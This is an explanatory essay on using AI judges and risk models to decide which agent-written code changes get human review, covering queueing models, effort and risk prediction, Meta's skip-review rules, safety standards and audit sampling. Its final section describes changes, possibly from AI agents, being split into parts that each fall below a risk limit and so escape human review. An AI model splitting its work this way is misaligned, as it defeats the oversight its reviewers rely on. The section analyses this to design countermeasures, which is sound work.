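Many organizations require a person to approve everything, and use AI review only to send bad work back before a person sees it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this arrangement as a network of queues. AI agents produce outputs, an AI judge can screen them, and people make the final decision. Anything the judge or a person rejects goes back to the agents. Lin and Zhang look for the share of outputs the judge should screen to get the most work approved per hour.

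In one example, 30 percent of outputs are wrong. The judge accepts 20 percent of the wrong outputs and rejects 10 percent of the correct ones. Out of 100 outputs, it passes 69, of which 63 are correct. A person who would have approved 70 percent of unscreened outputs approves 91 percent of the screened ones, and so finishes 30 percent more work in the same time. However, seven correct outputs in every 100 are sent back for unnecessary rework.

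Whether that price is worth paying depends on who is busiest. The example has five agents that each produce 20 outputs per period, three judges that each screen 30, and people who each review 10. The formulas give these policies:

| Number of people | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Up to 6.2 | Screen everything |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | Keep the judges fully busy and send the excess straight to people |
| 7.2 to 10 | Screen less, even though the judges have time to spare |
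| More than 10 | Screen nothing |

In the third row, the agents are fully busy, so redoing correct work displaces new work. With eight people, the best policy is to screen about 65 percent of outputs. In the last row, people can read everything the agents produce. Most software teams are probably near the top of this table, since they can add agents more easily than reviewers. When agents have spare capacity, the best policy in the model never reduces screening to save their time.

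Screening changes with a judge raises the share of correct ones that reach human reviewers only if the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate add up to less than 100 percent. GPT-6 Astra's two rates in the BOBA test add up to 98 percent, so it would send back more than half of the correct changes and barely raise that share.

Even a good judge helps little if most changes are already correct. Screening the agents' Django patches with Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort would raise the share that people approve from 83 to 91 percent, so each person would finish 9 percent more work. A perfect judge would add only 20 percent, because people would still have to read every correct change. A team whose volume has doubled therefore can't keep up by screening alone, and has to let some changes skip human review or make each review shorter.

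Lin and Zhang assume that people never make mistakes, so their model can't show how AI review affects the number of defects that escape. AI review could reduce that number, because a reviewer who misses 20 percent of wrong changes will release fewer of them if fewer reach her. But it could also make her miss a larger share, because she may read less carefully once an AI reviewer has passed the change.

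The model also covers teams with several kinds of work. Suppose the judge is strict about one kind and lenient about another, and doesn't have time to screen both. When people are scarce, it should screen the kind it judges strictly, because 95 percent of the work it passes is correct, compared with 85 percent for the other kind. When agents are scarce, it should screen the kind it judges leniently, because only 16 percent of the work it rejects is correct, compared with 28 percent for the other kind.

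In Lin and Zhang's simulations, queues grew without limit unless the system restricted how many tasks agents could start, even with the best screening shares. This supports the cap on open pull requests that some teams already use.

### Predicting review effort

A team needs to predict which changes deserve attention. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They trained a model on 33,707 agent-written pull requests to predict whether a pull request will be in the top 20 percent by number of reviews and comments. The model uses only information available when the agent submits the change, such as its size and the types of file it modifies.

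The model reached an AUC of 0.96, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing would give 0.5. A team that used the model to select a fifth of its pull requests would find 69 percent of the high-effort ones. But pull request size alone gave an AUC of 0.93, and the model's AUC fell to 0.83 in repositories it wasn't trained on.

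Review effort is also a poor measure of risk. The discount rule is only a dozen lines long, and a reviewer who doesn't think of gift cards will approve it without comment. Low effort can mean that nobody looked. In the same data, 28.3 percent of the pull requests merged within a minute, which is too fast for a careful reading. A model trained on such records predicts how much people will discuss a change, not how dangerous it is. It can still help a team schedule its reviewers' time, or send a sprawling change back to its author before anyone starts reading.

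Predicting how much review effort a change will need is harder than finding the fifth of changes that will need the most. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used the same public dataset but included human-written changes. Its models explained 20 percent of the variation in the number of comments and 12 percent of the variation in time to merge. Much of the rest probably depends on who is available to review and how each project works.

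They also predicted whether a pull request would merge, with an F1 score of 0.958. That is barely better than always predicting a merge, which scored 0.957 because nearly 92 percent of the pull requests merged.

### Predicting risk

Meta predicts harm more directly, using models trained on past changes that caused severe incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes these models, which Meta built for periods such as Black Friday, when it used to stop almost all releases. One is a regression that uses about a dozen facts, including how many files a change touches, how well its author knows them, and whether those files have caused incidents before. Another is a language model that reads the change itself. The table shows how many of the changes that caused severe incidents each model would have held back.

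| Share of changes held back | Regression | Language model trained on past incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

This is much better than chance, but most of the dangerous changes are outside the tenth ranked riskiest. Holding a change back prevents an incident only if somebody finds the defect. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the defects in the changes they receive, reviewing the tenth that the language model ranks riskiest would prevent about a quarter of the incidents.

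Meta's automated review system, RADAR, now uses a newer version of this score to decide which changes can skip human review. According to Adams and colleagues, changes written by people must be among the safest 5 percent to qualify, changes from most AI tools among the safest 20 percent, and changes from tools with a good record among the safest 50 percent. One group at Meta relies on the AI reviewer alone for bot-written changes.

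The score is one of several checks. An AI reviewer also has to rate its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 and find no sign of risk. Code that affects financial reporting always goes to a person. Meta's main code-editing agent works from preset instructions for each kind of task, and each set of instructions needs 60 days without a production incident before its changes can skip review. Approved bot changes also wait before they merge, so that a person can still reject them.

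These layers make sense because, in the 2024 results, the half of changes that the models rated safest still contained 11 to 15 percent of those that caused severe incidents. When Meta relaxed one limit from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50 percent, Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety. However, they report incident rates only for the whole rollout, so the published figures can't show the effect of relaxing the limit.

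Amazon's Prime Video blocks all commits during live events, although about 5 percent of them cause incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). The company tested a model that predicts a commit's risk from the edited code alone. On held-out data, the model caught 78.8 percent of the risky commits, and 92.6 percent of its warnings were right. If live traffic gave the same results, the company could release about 96 percent of its commits during an event, and roughly one in 90 of those would cause an incident. Prime Video planned to run the model alongside live events before using it to make decisions. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that another large company, which it does not name, has already replaced complete freezes with risk-based limits.

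### Testing a rule for skipping review

A team can test such a rule without risk in shadow mode, which means reviewing everything and recording what the rule would have skipped. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an ongoing test of this kind for reviews in which one company's model checks another's work.

In one pilot, agents answered 20 questions about a codebase, and a model from another developer reviewed each answer. A Claude model checked the findings against the code and judged that eight of the 20 reviews had found something that mattered. The true rate could be anywhere from 19.1 to 63.9 percent. The tasks involved analysis rather than code changes, so the pilot gives only a rough idea of how often code review would find something.

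A good rule would skip the other 12 reviews. Xu and Chen's rule uses a very small language model that is given the type of task, the length of the answer and any errors along the way, but not the answer itself. The rule should miss fewer important findings than skipping at random would. If K of N reviews are skipped at random, and M of the N would have found something important, an average of K × M / N of those M reviews are missed. Skipping five of the 20 pilot reviews at random would miss two on average.

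Xu and Chen have no result yet. They set aside their first 25 observations after finding that their software could count a crashed review as complete, and by October 7, 2026, they had collected eight new ones. They plan to stop at 80 skipped reviews or 400 reviews in all. Even if none of 80 skipped reviews would have found anything important, the true share of skipped reviews that would have could still be as high as 4.5 percent. Xu develops the tool that runs these reviews and may profit from it.

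### Setting rigor by possible harm

Safety engineers have long divided up verification by how much harm a failure could cause, which doesn't require predicting which changes are wrong. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those require checking by someone other than the author.

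| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number that need independence rises sixfold. Tests at level C must run every statement, and those at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

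IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, sets four integrity levels based on how severe and how likely the consequences of an error would be. It also defines three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers form their own understanding of the problem, managerial independence means a separate organization decides what to check, and financial independence means someone else controls the checkers' budget. Reviewing code with a model from a different AI developer provides some technical independence at most. If a manager trying to meet a release deadline can also lower the reviewer's effort setting, the review has neither managerial nor financial independence.

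Both standards assign the level to a part of the system instead of an individual change. If the shop put its checkout in the top class, a person would read the dozen-line discount rule however safe it looked. The weakness is that harmless edits to critical code get as much scrutiny as risky ones. Meta once had experts list risky parts of its codebase and froze changes to them. Abreu and colleagues report that the lists needed constant maintenance and blocked changes that only edited comments.

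A team could combine the two approaches by basing the minimum review on possible harm and letting a risk score add to it but never reduce it. The minimum could also depend on the kind of change. The practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* already do something similar. Only 12.1 percent would probably accept an AI-written performance change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests, far fewer than would accept a small cleanup.

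### Auditing the changes that nobody reviewed

Whatever rule a team uses to skip reviews, it learns about a skipped defect only when the defect causes trouble. Reviewing a random sample of the skipped changes reveals some of these defects earlier. In the example of 100 changes, this sampling can even reduce the expected loss. A team that recognizes only five risky changes has 15 reviews left. If it uses them on the changes that look most suspicious and they all turn out to be ordinary, the expected loss is 180.5. If it instead picks 15 at random from the other 95 changes, the expected loss is 171.3, and there is a 59 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of the risky changes it overlooked.

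Only a large audit can show that skipping review is safe. If people find no defects in n randomly chosen changes, the share of defective changes could still be as high as about 3/n. A clean audit of 60 changes therefore rules out only rates above 5 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes 300 clean changes, or 225 hours at 45 minutes each. If the auditors miss 40 percent of defects, those 300 changes rule out only rates above about 1.7 percent.

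Small audits are even less informative about how well a reviewer detects defects. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items have defects. A random sample of 100 contains about two of these, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

A team can get more from the same audit hours by auditing doubtful changes at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose it skips review of 800 changes with low risk scores and 200 with medium ones, then audits 40 from each group. It finds one defect in the first group and four in the second. Each audited change represents 20 changes in the first group and five in the second, so the estimate is 20 + 20, or 40 defects. Scaling up the five defects found in 80 audits to all 1,000 changes, without weighting, would have given more than 60.

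AI review can also make a small audit more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticizes justifying an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, and asks how many human reviews are needed alongside it. A common approach is to have the AI judge every change and have people check a random sample to correct its total. For example, if the AI flags 30 of 1,000 skipped changes, and people find five wrong in a random 100 where the AI flagged three, the AI undercounted by two in that sample. That scales to 20 in 1,000, so the corrected estimate is 50. If the AI's verdicts are usually right, this method takes fewer human reviews than an ordinary audit of the same precision. The estimate stays accurate on average even if they aren't.

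### Splitting changes to avoid review

When a team requires human review only for changes above a risk limit, authors have a reason to keep their changes below it. Suppose the limit is an expected loss of 10. A change with an expected loss of 20 needs a reviewer, but if its author submits it in four equal parts, each has an expected loss of about 5 and none needs review, even though the total risk is the same. An agent might split a change this way without intending to evade review, simply because it was instructed to keep changes small.

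Small changes are easier to review, so forbidding splits would make review worse. The team should instead add up the risk of related changes, such as those that belong to one task or touch the same files within a week. Meta's daily limits on changes from each automated source serve a similar purpose. Random audits also help. If the team audits a tenth of all skipped changes, a change split into four parts has a 34 percent chance of having at least one part audited, compared with 10 percent for a change left whole.

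Adding up the risk of related changes misses combinations that nobody thought to relate. One developer at the shop might add gift cards to the catalog in March, and another might add the discount in May. Each change is small, correct and low-risk by itself, but together they cause a loss.
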